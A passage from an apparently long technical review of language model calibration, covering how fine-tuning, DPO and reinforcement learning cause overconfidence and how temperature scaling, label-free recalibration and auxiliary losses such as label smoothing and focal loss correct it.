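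They explain the difference with a simplified generator that goes off course whenever it produces a token that it saw only once in training. Let the frequency of the r-th most common token be proportional to 1/r^α. The chance of producing such a rare token then falls with the number of training tokens, m, as

m^(1/α − 1)

In the two prose datasets α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero, meaning that more data adds new rare tokens almost as fast as it makes the old ones familiar. In the code dataset α is 1.5 and the exponent is −0.33, close to the measured value. Three datasets are too few to establish the relationship, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge.

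Entropy drift is a form of underconfidence, so raising the temperature would make it worse. It can also make later training look better than it is. Instruction tuning (fine-tuning on instructions and responses) lowers the entropy of generated text, which narrows the gap between that entropy and the log loss on human text, but Cao and colleagues found that it also raises the log loss. In the largest models, entropy fell below the log loss, although the effect of size varied between model families. Part of the rise in log loss may be because a chat model is no longer trained to continue Wikipedia articles.

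### Supervised fine-tuning: five conflicting results

Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, report that SFT worsens calibration, even though it normally uses cross-entropy, which might be expected to preserve it. They compared open models with and without instruction tuning on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and the tuned versions were visibly more overconfident. Such comparisons can't always isolate the effect of SFT, because developers often also train their chat models with preference optimisation.

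Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned models themselves, which gives cleaner evidence because the base model and the test stayed the same while the fine-tuning data changed. LLaMA3-8B had an ECE on MMLU of 0.113 after SFT on Alpaca, 0.050 after Tulu3 and 0.038 after OpenHermes, so the choice of data changed the ECE threefold. For Gemma2-2B, the ECE was between 0.34 and 0.36 after all three datasets. Because it hardly depended on the data, the cause is suggested to be something the three runs share, such as the base model or the training settings. Testing the base checkpoint would help to separate these.

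They attribute the damage to SFT data and MMLU questions coming from different distributions. They cite a theorem that bounds the error on new data by several terms, one of which grows as the model's internal features become less diverse. They also cite earlier work showing that fine-tuning reduces this diversity. The argument is plausible but indirect. A higher upper bound doesn't mean the error itself is higher, and the theorem assumes an additive model with pairwise Gaussian features, which is very different from a transformer.

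In *HypeLoRA*, Trojan and Gebala (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge whether sentences are grammatical (the CoLA dataset) and whether film reviews are positive (SST-2). Calibration error (ECE) rose in every configuration as training went on, even while task scores were still improving. RoBERTa is an encoder, used here as a classifier with two possible outputs, so this experiment is an intermediate case between the image classifiers of 2017 and language models that predict the next token.

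In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning harmed calibration mostly through examples that the model could already answer. The researchers sorted the training questions of OpenBookQA, a science quiz, into known and unknown by checking whether Llama3-8B answered them correctly over several attempts. They then built six training sets of equal size, from all unknown to all known. ECE rose as the share of known examples grew. The same pattern appeared with other datasets, with three other models, and when the researchers updated all the weights instead of an adapter.

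The learning curves show why. On known examples, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept climbing, which reflects the same incentive that Guo and colleagues described in image classifiers. On unknown examples, accuracy and confidence rose together. But unknown examples aren't necessarily safe indefinitely, since a model that trains on them for long enough will know them too. Deleting known examples isn't a reliable remedy either. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of them, calibration improved on the ARC-Challenge dataset but worsened on OpenBookQA.

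Fine-tuning can also improve calibration. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) trained Ministral 3 8B Instruct to predict whether a reader of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment, given that reader's earlier reactions. They trained it for one pass on 57,185 cases from 3,247 readers and tested it on 13,759 cases from 783 other readers. ECE fell from 0.2004 to 0.0056, and accuracy rose from 0.536 to 0.758. The 3B version's ECE fell almost as much, from 0.165 to 0.009.

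Fine-tuning slightly raised the 8B model's average confidence, from 0.736 to 0.753. These averages combine the model's accuracy with the confidence that Schwager and colleagues report separately for right and wrong predictions. Since confidence rose, most of the gap between confidence and accuracy closed because the model became right more often. The difference in confidence between right and wrong predictions also grew, from 0.03 to 0.12, so confidence better distinguished the two.

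The fifth result concerns how well confidence ranks outputs by quality. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measures this with the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 1 if the ranking is perfect and 0 if it is random. The paper covers 12 confidence scores, six models and three tasks (translation, question answering and mathematics). After SFT, the ratio was worse in 112 of the 216 combinations and better in 104, and it fell by as much as 0.290 between consecutive epochs (passes over the training data). A model can become much more confident about everything without changing this ranking, so the ratio can't detect overconfidence as defined here.

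The even split between better and worse may also be partly an artefact. Some of the 12 scores, such as entropy, are high when a model is unsure. Unless the sign is reversed, an entropy score that becomes more informative will count as worse. The published changes suggest that this happened. For BART, a small older model, the ratio on translation rose by 0.209 for average token probability and fell by 0.208 for average token entropy. With average token probability alone, the ranking improved in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, and four of the five declines were on mathematics. Some of these changes were no larger than the variation between training runs.

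The same study offers some evidence on confidence levels. Average token probabilities drifted upwards from epoch to epoch on most outputs, whether or not the outputs improved. For Llama 3.1 8B on question answering, the study classes 51% of test outputs as gaining confidence while losing quality, and 12% as losing confidence while gaining quality.

### Do data size, repetition and label noise explain the conflict?

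Comparing ECE across these studies is misleading, because a model's accuracy limits how large its ECE can get. A model that is right 95% of the time can be overconfident by at most 0.05 on average. It is more informative to compare accuracy plus ECE, which equals average confidence if a model is overconfident at every level. The table shows this sum for LoRA fine-tuning runs by Wang and colleagues (Llama3-8B) and by Trojan and Gebala (RoBERTa). The last row uses the average calculated above for Ministral.

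| Model and task | Training examples | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, WinoGrande (small) | 580 | 78.0% | 0.205 | 98.5% |
| Llama3-8B, WinoGrande (medium) | 2,258 | 84.5% | 0.148 | 99.3% |
| Llama3-8B, OpenBookQA | 4,452 | 84.8% | 0.112 | 96.0% |
| Llama3-8B, BoolQ | 8,427 | 90.1% | 0.095 | 99.6% |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 67,000 | 95.0% | 0.046 | 99.6% |
| RoBERTa, QNLI | 105,000 | 93.1% | 0.036 | 96.7% |
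| Ministral 3 8B, likes and dislikes | 57,185 | 75.8% | 0.006 | 75.3% |

Increasing the **data size** lowered the ECE on WinoGrande, but only because the model made fewer mistakes. The two WinoGrande rows use the same kind of question and the same number of test questions, and quadrupling the training data cut the ECE from 0.205 to 0.148. The implied confidence didn't fall, and the model was nearly certain of everything in both cases. The same was true on SST-2, with more than a hundred times as much data as the smallest run. Its ECE is low, but close to the maximum that its accuracy allows. More data may still help by reducing the need for repetition, but these results don't show that it makes a model's confidence a better guide to whether it is right.

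The evidence against **repetition** is stronger, because some of it comes from following single training runs. In Trojan and Gebala's experiments, ECE rose with further training on the same data. In Wang and colleagues' runs on known examples, confidence kept rising after accuracy had stopped rising. Schwager and colleagues made only one pass, so each case was new to the model. They didn't try a second or third pass, which would show how much their result depends on the cases being new.

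**Label noise**, combined with the single pass, probably helped them too. Readers' reactions are hard to predict, and similar comments with similar histories get both likes and dislikes. In a single pass the model had little chance to memorise individual reactions, so matching their frequencies gave it the lowest loss. With repeated passes, it could have memorised the noise and become overconfident. Most quiz questions, by contrast, have one clear answer, so training on them does little to limit confidence. None of these studies varied only the noise, so its contribution remains a hypothesis.

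Two further differences matter at least as much. One is whether the test resembles the training data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA and then tested it on other subjects. Its accuracy was 84.8% on OpenBookQA and 73.5% on psychology questions, and its ECE was 0.112 and 0.234 respectively. These figures imply an average confidence of about 96% on OpenBookQA and 97% on psychology, so the model was less accurate on psychology but no less confident. Schwager and colleagues tested on new readers of the same website and kept the task the same, which makes calibration much easier than going from instruction data to MMLU.

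The effect of SFT on calibration also depends on how well calibrated the model was beforehand. SFT can do little to improve a well-calibrated base model but can make it much worse. Ministral 3 8B Instruct had plenty of room to improve, since it started with an ECE of 0.20 on a task where it was right barely more than half the time. Reports that SFT harms or improves calibration can both be accurate, but they aren't much use without the ECE before and after.

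The studies are consistent with what cross-entropy rewards. Calibration is best after a single pass over many varied examples of the task the model will be tested on, and worst when training continues on examples the model already answers correctly. Repeating examples has the most direct support as a cause of overconfidence, so the first thing to try when fine-tuning a model is stopping when the held-out loss reaches its minimum. This requires only the evaluations.

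### Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning

The later stages optimise other objectives, and some of these make overconfidence the best strategy. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a response typically earns 1 if it passes the check and 0 if it fails, so the expected reward is the probability of producing a correct answer. Maximising this probability is equivalent to minimising the loss 1 − p. As shown earlier, a model that minimises this loss assigns a probability of 1 to an outcome that occurs 70% of the time.

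Suppose a model can't tell apart a large set of questions, 70% of which have the answer A and 30% the answer B. If it answers A 70% of the time and B otherwise, it scores 0.58 on average, while a model that always answers A scores 0.70. Always answering A gets the most answers right, but it leaves the model with a confidence of 1.00 and an accuracy of 0.70.

Developers often add a penalty equal to a constant k times the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model. The best policy then multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(expected reward / k) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the starting model gave A and B their true probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, and k is 0.1, the odds of A rise from 7/3 to about 127, and its probability becomes 0.992. A larger k keeps the probability closer to 0.70, but any finite k still raises it above 0.70. Real training usually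 stops short of the optimum, so the actual shift would be in the same direction but probably smaller.

Preference optimisation can do the same thing to a difference of opinion. DPO uses the loss

−ln σ(kΔ)

where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and Δ is how much training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. Suppose that people prefer response A to response B in 70% of comparisons. The expected loss is lowest when σ(kΔ) = 0.70, so Δ has to be ln(7/3) / k, which is 8.47 for k = 0.1. If the starting model gave the two responses equal probability, it will now choose A over B 99.98% of the time. The 30% who preferred B have almost disappeared from its outputs.

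Researchers call this preference collapse. It happens even though DPO's loss is a kind of cross-entropy and a proper scoring rule for σ(kΔ), which predicts what people will prefer. In this example, σ(kΔ) correctly settles at 0.70, but the model's own probabilities match the preferences only if k = 1. If each pair has a single label and the model can tell the pairs apart, no finite Δ minimizes the loss, and the log-odds can keep growing as long as training continues.

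Xiao and colleagues argue that the collapse spreads to multiple-choice questions. In their account, a model that has learned to concentrate its probability on one kind of response also concentrates it on one option, whether or not it knows the answer. The reasoning so far doesn't involve multiple-choice letters, and people's preferences between two responses aren't the same as the probability that an answer is right. The claim is about how training generalises, so it needs evidence from checkpoints as well as a formula.

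Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version after SFT, and a version after SFT and DPO. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, more so than the other two. Because each version was built from the one before it, this comparison is more informative than one between unrelated base and chat models, though it covers only one training recipe. When chat models in their wider set of tests were miscalibrated, they were typically overconfident.

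Xie, Liu and Yao similarly found that SFT brought confidence closer to accuracy, whereas reinforcement learning and DPO made confidence less reliable. They attribute the difference to the training objectives, since SFT fits the probabilities of the observed answers, while reinforcement learning rewards the model for exploiting whichever answer scores best.

Such overconfidence comes from the later training objectives, not from cross-entropy on text. This limits what a calibration term in SFT can achieve. If DPO follows SFT, it can undo the improvement, so the correction has to be made during or after the preference stage.

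## Fitting a temperature after training

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number T. It works on a finished model, so it can correct overconfidence from any stage of training, including DPO and reinforcement learning. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. Guo and colleagues popularised the method for modern neural networks in 2017, when they compared it with more elaborate corrections and found that it was often the most effective. The idea is older, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026) note in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*. In 1958 the statistician David Cox fitted the same parameter to yes/no forecasts to test their calibration.

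### The procedure

1. Collect questions with known answers that the model hasn't trained on, from the task it will be used for. Split them into a calibration set and a test set.
2. Run the frozen model once on every question, with the prompt it will have in use, and save the logits of the answer options.
3. Find the T that gives the lowest average log loss on the calibration set.
4. Apply that T to the test set, and report ECE and log loss before and after.

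The search in step 3 uses the saved logits, so the model doesn't need to be run again. As shown earlier, the loss has a single minimum, so any standard optimiser or a simple grid search will find it.

It may seem odd to correct a model with the same loss that trained it. Mattei and Loureiro's main explanation is that a single parameter fitted on fresh data can hardly overfit, whereas a large network can. (They add that overfitting may not be the whole story, since large networks can overfit without losing accuracy.)

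Some researchers instead choose the T with the lowest ECE. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) did this for Gemma 3 12B on questions about latitude and got T = 3.3. Log loss is the safer criterion because ECE isn't a proper scoring rule. ECE also jumps whenever an answer crosses from one bin to the next, so it can have several local minima as T varies.

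The fit fails if the model answers every calibration question correctly, because a lower T then always reduces the loss and the best T is zero. This can easily happen by chance. A model that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of getting 20 out of 20 questions right, and the fit would then make it certain of every answer. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding values of T below 1 or smoothing the labels slightly, though a larger calibration set is better.

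The opposite failure is an infinite T. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition for avoiding this with a closely related objective, and the same condition applies to labelled data. The loss is lowest at a finite T only if the right answer's logit is, on average, higher than the mean logit of all the options. Otherwise, the logits predict the answer no better than guessing, and the lowest loss comes from giving every option the same probability.

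A third problem is that software may already have applied a temperature to the scores it returns, and successive temperatures multiply. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) describes this for Laya, a model that chooses among listed options. In one case the software had already divided the logits by 0.50 and the correct total temperature was 2.10, so the additional temperature needed was 2.10 / 0.50 = 4.2.

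### A worked example

Suppose a model answers questions with four options, and the logit of its preferred option is always 4 higher than each of the other three. Its confidence is then e⁴ / (e⁴ + 3) = 0.948. Dividing the logits by a temperature of T = 2 reduces the lead to 2 and the confidence to e² / (e² + 3) = 0.711.

| T | Confidence | Log loss at 70% accuracy | Log loss at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
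| 1 | 0.948 | 1.253 | 0.253 |
| 2 | 0.711 | 0.941 | 0.441 |

If the model is right 70% of the time, a temperature of T = 2 cuts its overconfidence from 0.25 to 0.01 and lowers the log loss. In a domain where the model is right 95% of the time, its original confidence almost matches its accuracy, and the same temperature makes it underconfident by 0.24.

The best T for the first domain is 2.06, which brings the confidence to 0.70. In this example T depends only on the measured accuracy, so we can work out how the number of calibration questions affects the fit. With 500 questions, a 95% interval for the accuracy runs from about 0.66 to 0.74, which puts T between 1.87 and 2.27. With 50 questions, the interval for T widens to between about 1.5 and 2.9. On real data, the usual way to get such an interval is the bootstrap, which refits T on many random resamples of the calibration set.

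Now suppose the calibration set has equal numbers of questions from both domains. Overall accuracy is 82.5%, the fitted T is 1.51, and the model's confidence is 0.825 on every question. The ECE on the mixture is zero, although the model is overconfident by 0.125 in one domain and underconfident by 0.125 in the other.

### What a temperature can and can't change

Since rescaling the logits doesn't change their order, the model's accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove several further properties for a single prediction:

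- Raising T always increases the entropy, unless the options are already tied, and lowers the probability of the top option.
- Of all distributions with a given entropy, the one that temperature scaling produces is the closest to the original in KL divergence. This holds if the model has one top option and gives none of the options zero probability.
- Temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes the top answer.

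Matrix scaling computes each new logit as a weighted sum of all the old ones plus a constant. It is more flexible than a single temperature T, but it can change the model's answers, and for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens it would need about a billion weights. A more flexible method that still preserves every answer has to be nonlinear, for example by letting T depend on the input.

Temperature scaling also works without the raw logits, as long as the probabilities of all the options are available. Raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the same probabilities as dividing the logits by T. The top option's probability alone is enough only when there are two options, because it then determines the other probability.

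Temperature scaling doesn't change a model's top answer, so it can't correct a wrong one. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) rescaled saved Yes/No logits from models that had judged whether one thing directly causes another. Higher temperatures lowered the ECE of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model but barely changed its ability to separate the two classes.

With more than two options, changing T can change which questions the model is most confident about. Suppose that on one question the preferred option's logit is 4 higher than those of three equal rivals, and on another it is 2.8 higher than that of one rival, with the other two options far behind. The confidences are 0.948 and 0.943 at T = 1, but 0.711 and 0.802 at T = 2, so the order reverses. Someone who sends the least confident answers to a person for review might therefore send different ones after scaling.

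T also can't restore information that the logits don't contain. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a study of scientific question answering, found that models put nearly all their probability on one token because the gaps between logits were extremely large. It argues that differences in the size of these gaps are mostly noise, so no temperature could repair the calibration, but it didn't test this. A very large T could still bring average confidence down to average accuracy, but if the argument is right, the resulting confidences wouldn't help to tell good answers from bad ones.

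### Four aligned models, in and out of domain

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest figures on what happens when the calibration data don't match the task. It tests four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B and OLMo 2 7B from the Allen Institute for AI, a Mistral 7B model, and Vicuna 7B. The first three were trained with DPO. The paper lists Vicuna as an RLHF model, but the data it describes, about 125,000 user-shared conversations, is more typical of supervised fine-tuning.

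Jin and colleagues tested on a mixture of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA (medical entrance exams), OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge. They fitted the temperature T on other questions from the same mixture for the in-domain condition, and on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses, for the out-of-domain condition.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE before scaling | In-domain T | ECE | Out-of-domain T | ECE |
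|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu | 66.8% | 0.178 | 2.18 | 0.022 | 0.53 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna | 44.7% | 0.058 | 1.42 | 0.029 | 0.85 | 0.095 |
| OLMo 2 | 59.7% | 0.112 | 1.98 | 0.059 | 1.48 | 0.061 |
| Mistral | 59.8% | 0.335 | 6.44 | 0.056 | 2.00 | 0.274 |

The in-domain T lowered the ECE of all four models, and fitting it took less than a minute per model. T ranged from 1.42 to 6.44, so one model's value can't be assumed to suit another.

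The out-of-domain T was lower in every case. For Llama and Vicuna it was below 1, which made these overconfident models even more confident. Assuming Llama is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence rose from about 85% to 92% while its accuracy stayed at 67%. Mistral's T adjusted its confidence in the right direction, but by far too little. OLMo 2 had almost the same ECE under both temperatures, possibly because one left it slightly overconfident and the other slightly underconfident, and ECE doesn't show the direction of the error.

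Jin and colleagues don't specify what they fitted the out-of-domain T to, and how far these results generalise depends on this. Alpaca has no answer options, so they may have used the tokens of its written responses, or multiple-choice questions constructed from them. They mention such questions when discussing label smoothing, but reject them there because the right answer is always A and the alternatives are trivial. A model that gets nearly all of these questions right would receive a very low T, as with the calibration set of 20 correct answers. That could explain Llama's 0.53, though it fits less well with Mistral's 2.00.

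Either way, the calibration data differed from the test data in both format and subject. The results are good evidence that a T fitted on general instruction data can worsen calibration on exam questions. They are weaker evidence of what happens when a T fitted on one exam is used on another, a more common case in which the damage may be much smaller.

The same problem can arise within one dataset. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained a small network to find groups of similar inputs on which a model was consistently overconfident or underconfident. They applied it to 12 base models on four datasets. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the calibration error in the worst group was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error, and that group contained 41% of the test examples on average. Fitting a single T improved calibration overall but often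 worsened it on examples where the model had been well calibrated, as in the mixture of two domains above. The ECE is therefore worth checking separately for each subject or question type, and a separate T is worth fitting where the ECEs differ and there are enough questions.

### Predicting the temperature from the input

Fitting a separate T for each task requires labelled questions from each task. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, avoid this by training a small network to predict T. For each prompt, the network takes the language model's internal features and outputs a temperature. The average over the prompts in a dataset becomes the T for that dataset. They train the network on labelled questions from many tasks to minimise the log loss, with a mild penalty that favours temperatures near 1. Setting T for a new task then requires only unlabelled prompts.

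The method slows the model down by about 0.5%. A network trained on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2-Chat also improved the calibration of the 70-billion-parameter version. Shen and colleagues claim only that the method works on new tasks similar to those in training, so it partly solves the domain problem.

A study found that a single temperature per dataset worked better than one per question. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead predicted a temperature for every token. They added one transformer layer that takes the model's last hidden state as input, and trained it on the Alpaca GPT-4 instruction data. The method still divides each token's logits by a single positive number, so the ranking of possible next tokens doesn't change.

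For Llama-2-7b-Chat on MMLU, the ECE was 0.298 without scaling, 0.270 with a single temperature and 0.125 with adaptive temperatures. On TruthfulQA, the corresponding values were 0.507, 0.492 and 0.197. Scaling helped less for Qwen-7b-Chat on TriviaQA, where the values were 0.272, 0.269 and 0.254.

This comparison puts the single T at a disadvantage, because Xie and colleagues fitted it on the instruction data too. Most tokens in a written response don't carry the answer, so a T that suits the average token may not suit the answer letter in a multiple-choice test. The experiment shows that adaptive temperatures transfer better from instruction data, but not that they beat a single T fitted on the task itself.

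Much of the gain also came from a different loss. When the model's top token is right, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy with weight 1 − α. When that token is wrong, the loss has weight α and pulls the prediction towards equal probabilities for all tokens. With plain cross-entropy, the adaptive layer still had an ECE of 0.226 on MMLU.

α determines which confidence minimizes the loss. Suppose the top token is right 70% of the time, and the layer could produce any distribution. At α = 0.5, the loss would be lowest at a confidence of almost exactly 0.70, but at α = 0.6 it would be lowest at 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.18), or about 0.61. In Xie and colleagues' tests, α = 0.6 gave the lowest ECE on MMLU but worsened calibration on TriviaQA.

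### Fitting a temperature without labels

If labels aren't available, one can fit T using the base model's probabilities instead, since base models are often better calibrated than their post-trained versions. The fitted T minimizes the KL divergence between the post-trained model's temperature-scaled probabilities and the base model's. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) introduced a version of this called DACA, which uses only questions on which the two models choose the same answer.

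It makes sense to fit the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer, because they are then both right or both wrong, and the base model's confidence is a reasonable target. When they disagree, the base model's confidence is in a different answer. Suppose the post-trained model gives A a probability of 0.95, while the base model gives 0.60 to B and 0.20 to A. No temperature can make B the post-trained model's most likely answer, so the closest match is a nearly flat distribution. With enough questions like this, the fitted T will be far too high.

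But DACA discards a lot of data. In Luo, Lin and colleagues' tests, the base and post-trained models disagreed on a median of 29% of questions in MedMCQA and 47% in MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems. Their method, SupportCal, keeps these questions but gives them less weight. The weight is high if the base model assigned the post-trained model's answer nearly as much probability as its own, and if other base models of similar size also supported that answer. In the example above, the base model's support for A is 0.20 / 0.60 = 0.33. If the other models' average support is 0.60, the question gets a weight of 0.20.

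On MedMCQA, the average ECE over 12 models was 0.067 with DACA and 0.051 with SupportCal. On MathQA, the averages over seven models were 0.078 and 0.057. The difference between the two methods is usually small compared with how much both reduce ECE. On MedMCQA, Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.504 before scaling, 0.092 with DACA and 0.029 with SupportCal. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 0.231, 0.030 and 0.028.

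Luo, Lin and colleagues didn't compare SupportCal with a T fitted on labels. *BaseCal* (2026), which also uses the base model as a reference, compared its own method with labelled temperature scaling. The method performed about as well on TriviaQA and MMLU, and worse on the other three datasets. Labels are therefore still worth collecting where possible. Even a small labelled test set is useful, because a label-free method can't show whether the base model was well calibrated on these questions.

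### Free text and stated percentages

For a free-form answer, it isn't obvious which logits T should rescale. A T fitted on every token improves the next-token probabilities, but not necessarily the confidence in the answer. One solution is to calculate a single confidence c for the whole answer, such as the share of samples that agree with it, and rescale that number:

ĉ = σ(logit(c) / T)

Here logit(c) is ln(c / (1 − c)), σ is the logistic function from the discussion of DPO, and the labels mark each answer as right or wrong. This treats every answer as a prediction with two outcomes.

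The same formula works for percentages that a model states in words. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with RLVR, using medical questions from MedQA. The fitted T was about 47.9, which narrowed the range of the model's stated confidences from 0.5–1.0 to 0.50–0.62.

The huge T reflects severe overconfidence, but its exact value depends on how the software handles a stated confidence of 100%. That confidence has an infinite logit, so the software must replace it with a number just below 1, and a different number would have given a different T. The upper limit of 0.62 implies that the number was about 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. A stated 95% has a far smaller logit, and the same T reduces that confidence to 0.515.

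Rescaling also didn't make the model more useful for deciding which answers to accept. Luo, Wu and colleagues wanted a confidence threshold above which 75% of answers were right, but even among answers stated with 100% confidence, only 66.6% were. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the confidences, so the same answers stayed at the top and no threshold reached the target.

The formula also always leaves 0.5 at 0.5. If a model states 90% on every question and is right 40% of the time, no positive T can bring its confidence below 0.5. Platt scaling can correct this, because it multiplies logit(c) by a slope and then adds a constant. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) compared the two methods on stated confidences and found a positive fitted slope in all 22 combinations of model and task, so Platt scaling, like temperature scaling,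 didn't change the order of the answers there.

### The temperature that users set

Many interfaces to language models have a temperature setting that also divides the logits, but users choose it by taste to control how random the generated text is. A fitted T is estimated from labelled data and changes the confidence the software reports.

Using a fitted T as the sampling temperature can make answers worse. In the worked example, the model is right 70% of the time if it always gives its top answer. If it samples at T = 2 instead, it gives that answer only 71% of the time, and its accuracy drops to 53%. The software should therefore keep choosing the top answer and use T only to calculate confidence.

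The sampling temperature affects calibration when confidence is measured as the share of samples that agree. At a temperature near zero, nearly all the samples will be the same and the share will be close to 1.00, whatever the model's accuracy. A calibration figure based on sampled answers therefore has to be reported with the sampling temperature.

The guarantees for single predictions also do not extend to whole texts. Mattei and Loureiro give an example with two tokens, each with two possible values. The first token is almost a coin toss, at 0.51 to 0.49. The second is also almost a coin toss after the more likely first value, but nearly certain after the less likely one. A low temperature makes the model choose the more likely first value more often, so the second token is more often uncertain. In their example, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the entropy of the whole text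 from 1.077 to 1.053. The effect is small, and whether it matters in real language models is an open question.

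## Choosing an auxiliary term: what each formula rewards

Temperature scaling corrects a finished model. Methods that act during training usually minimise a sum of two losses:

cross-entropy + λ × auxiliary term

Expected cross-entropy is lowest when the model states the true probabilities. An auxiliary term can still help when training doesn't reach them, most often because the model has memorised its examples, but it can also move the optimum away from the true probabilities. We can find what a term rewards by calculating which stated probability q gives the lowest expected total loss for an outcome with true probability p.

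### Softening every prediction

The simplest terms make all predictions less extreme, whether or not the model is overconfident. **Label smoothing** does this by changing the target. With K tokens to choose from, the observed token's target falls from 1 to 1 − ε + ε/K, and every other token's target rises from 0 to ε/K. On average, a token with true probability p then has the target

(1 − ε)p + ε/K

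Label smoothing mixes the one-hot target with the uniform distribution, which gets weight ε. Since cross-entropy is proper, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is the true distribution mixed with the uniform one in the same way. With four options and ε = 0.1, an outcome that occurs 70% of the time gets a predicted probability of 0.655, so label smoothing makes a calibrated model slightly underconfident. Huang and colleagues rewrite the loss as cross-entropy plus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution to the model's distribution, weighted by λ = ε/(1 − ε).

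Label smoothing helps on memorised examples. Under plain cross-entropy, the gradient on an observed token's logit never reaches zero. With label smoothing, the gradient is zero when the token's predicted probability q equals 1 − ε + ε/K, so the logits stop growing.

In a language model, K is the size of the vocabulary. At the optimum, smoothing over the whole vocabulary hardly changes the confidence measured by a multiple-choice test that divides by the sum over the answer letters, as Xiao and colleagues do. Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, ε is 0.1, and the right answer is A 70% of the time and B 30%. The optimal probabilities are then 0.63 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.000003 for every other token. After the division, the confidence in A is 0.70 again. A memorised answer gets 0.90 before the division and 0.99999 after it.

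Smoothing can help in real training, which stops well short of the optimum. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned several models on Tulu3 data and found that smoothing lowered calibration error on MMLU with little effect on accuracy. The benefit was clear for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and much smaller for the 3- and 1-billion-parameter versions. They suggest that small models with large vocabularies are less able to become overconfident, so smoothing has less to correct.

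The **entropy penalty** subtracts λ times the entropy H(q) of the prediction from the cross-entropy. Setting the derivative to zero gives a condition that the best prediction satisfies for every token:

pᵢ = qᵢ × [1 + λ(ln qᵢ + H(q))]

This equation has no closed-form solution for q, but it is easy to solve numerically. The entropy penalty has a limited effect on extreme predictions, because entropy can't exceed ln K and so certainty raises the penalty by at most λ ln K. The label-smoothing term, by contrast, grows without limit as any token's probability approaches zero.

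**Focal loss** replaces cross-entropy with −(1 − q)^γ ln q, where q is the probability of the observed token. The factor (1 − q)^γ shrinks the loss on tokens that the model already predicts well. There is no λ, and γ sets the strength. For two outcomes, the best q satisfies

p / (1 − p) = h(1 − q) / h(q), where h(q) = (1 − q)^γ / q − γ(1 − q)^(γ−1) ln q

**Margin-based smoothing** penalises only large differences between logits. For each token, it measures how far the top logit's lead over that token exceeds a margin m, then sums these excesses and multiplies the total by λ. With two outcomes, the best q equals p as long as the log-odds of p are at most m. Beyond that, the best q stays at σ(m) until p exceeds σ(m) + λ, and then equals p − λ.

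The table compares the best predictions when there are two outcomes, of which the likelier has probability p.

| Loss | Settings | p = 0.70 | p = 0.95 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | none | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Label smoothing | ε = 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.905 | 0.95 |
| Entropy penalty | λ = 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.99995 |
| Focal loss | γ = 2 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Margin-based smoothing | λ = 0.1, m = 2 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

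If a model has memorised its training data, the last column applies to every example, because each observed outcome makes up 100% of its own group. Label smoothing then produces a confidence of 0.95 whether the outcome would recur 70% or 99% of the time. If the model carries this confidence over to new questions and gets 85% of them right, it is still overconfident by 0.10, and matching its accuracy would have required an ε of 0.30. The right ε therefore depends on the model's error rate on new questions, which is unknown before training.

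Focal loss has the most distorted optimum in the table, yet it can improve calibration in practice. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023), a survey, compares two classifiers trained on the same two-class task. The one trained with focal loss at γ = 5 is better calibrated than the one trained with cross-entropy, and nearly as accurate (83.4% against 83.8%). The likely reason is that focal loss pushes the classifier towards underconfidence, which offsets the overconfidence on new data caused by memorisation. How well the two effects cancel depends on the dataset and on γ.

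The right margin also depends on the number of classes K, which for a language model is the vocabulary size. If the penalty keeps the top logit's lead over every other logit to at most m, the top token's probability can't exceed 1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−m)). For m = 10, this limit is 0.9999 with four classes but only 0.41 with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A margin that works for a small classifier could therefore be far too small for a language model.

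### Measuring calibration error in each batch

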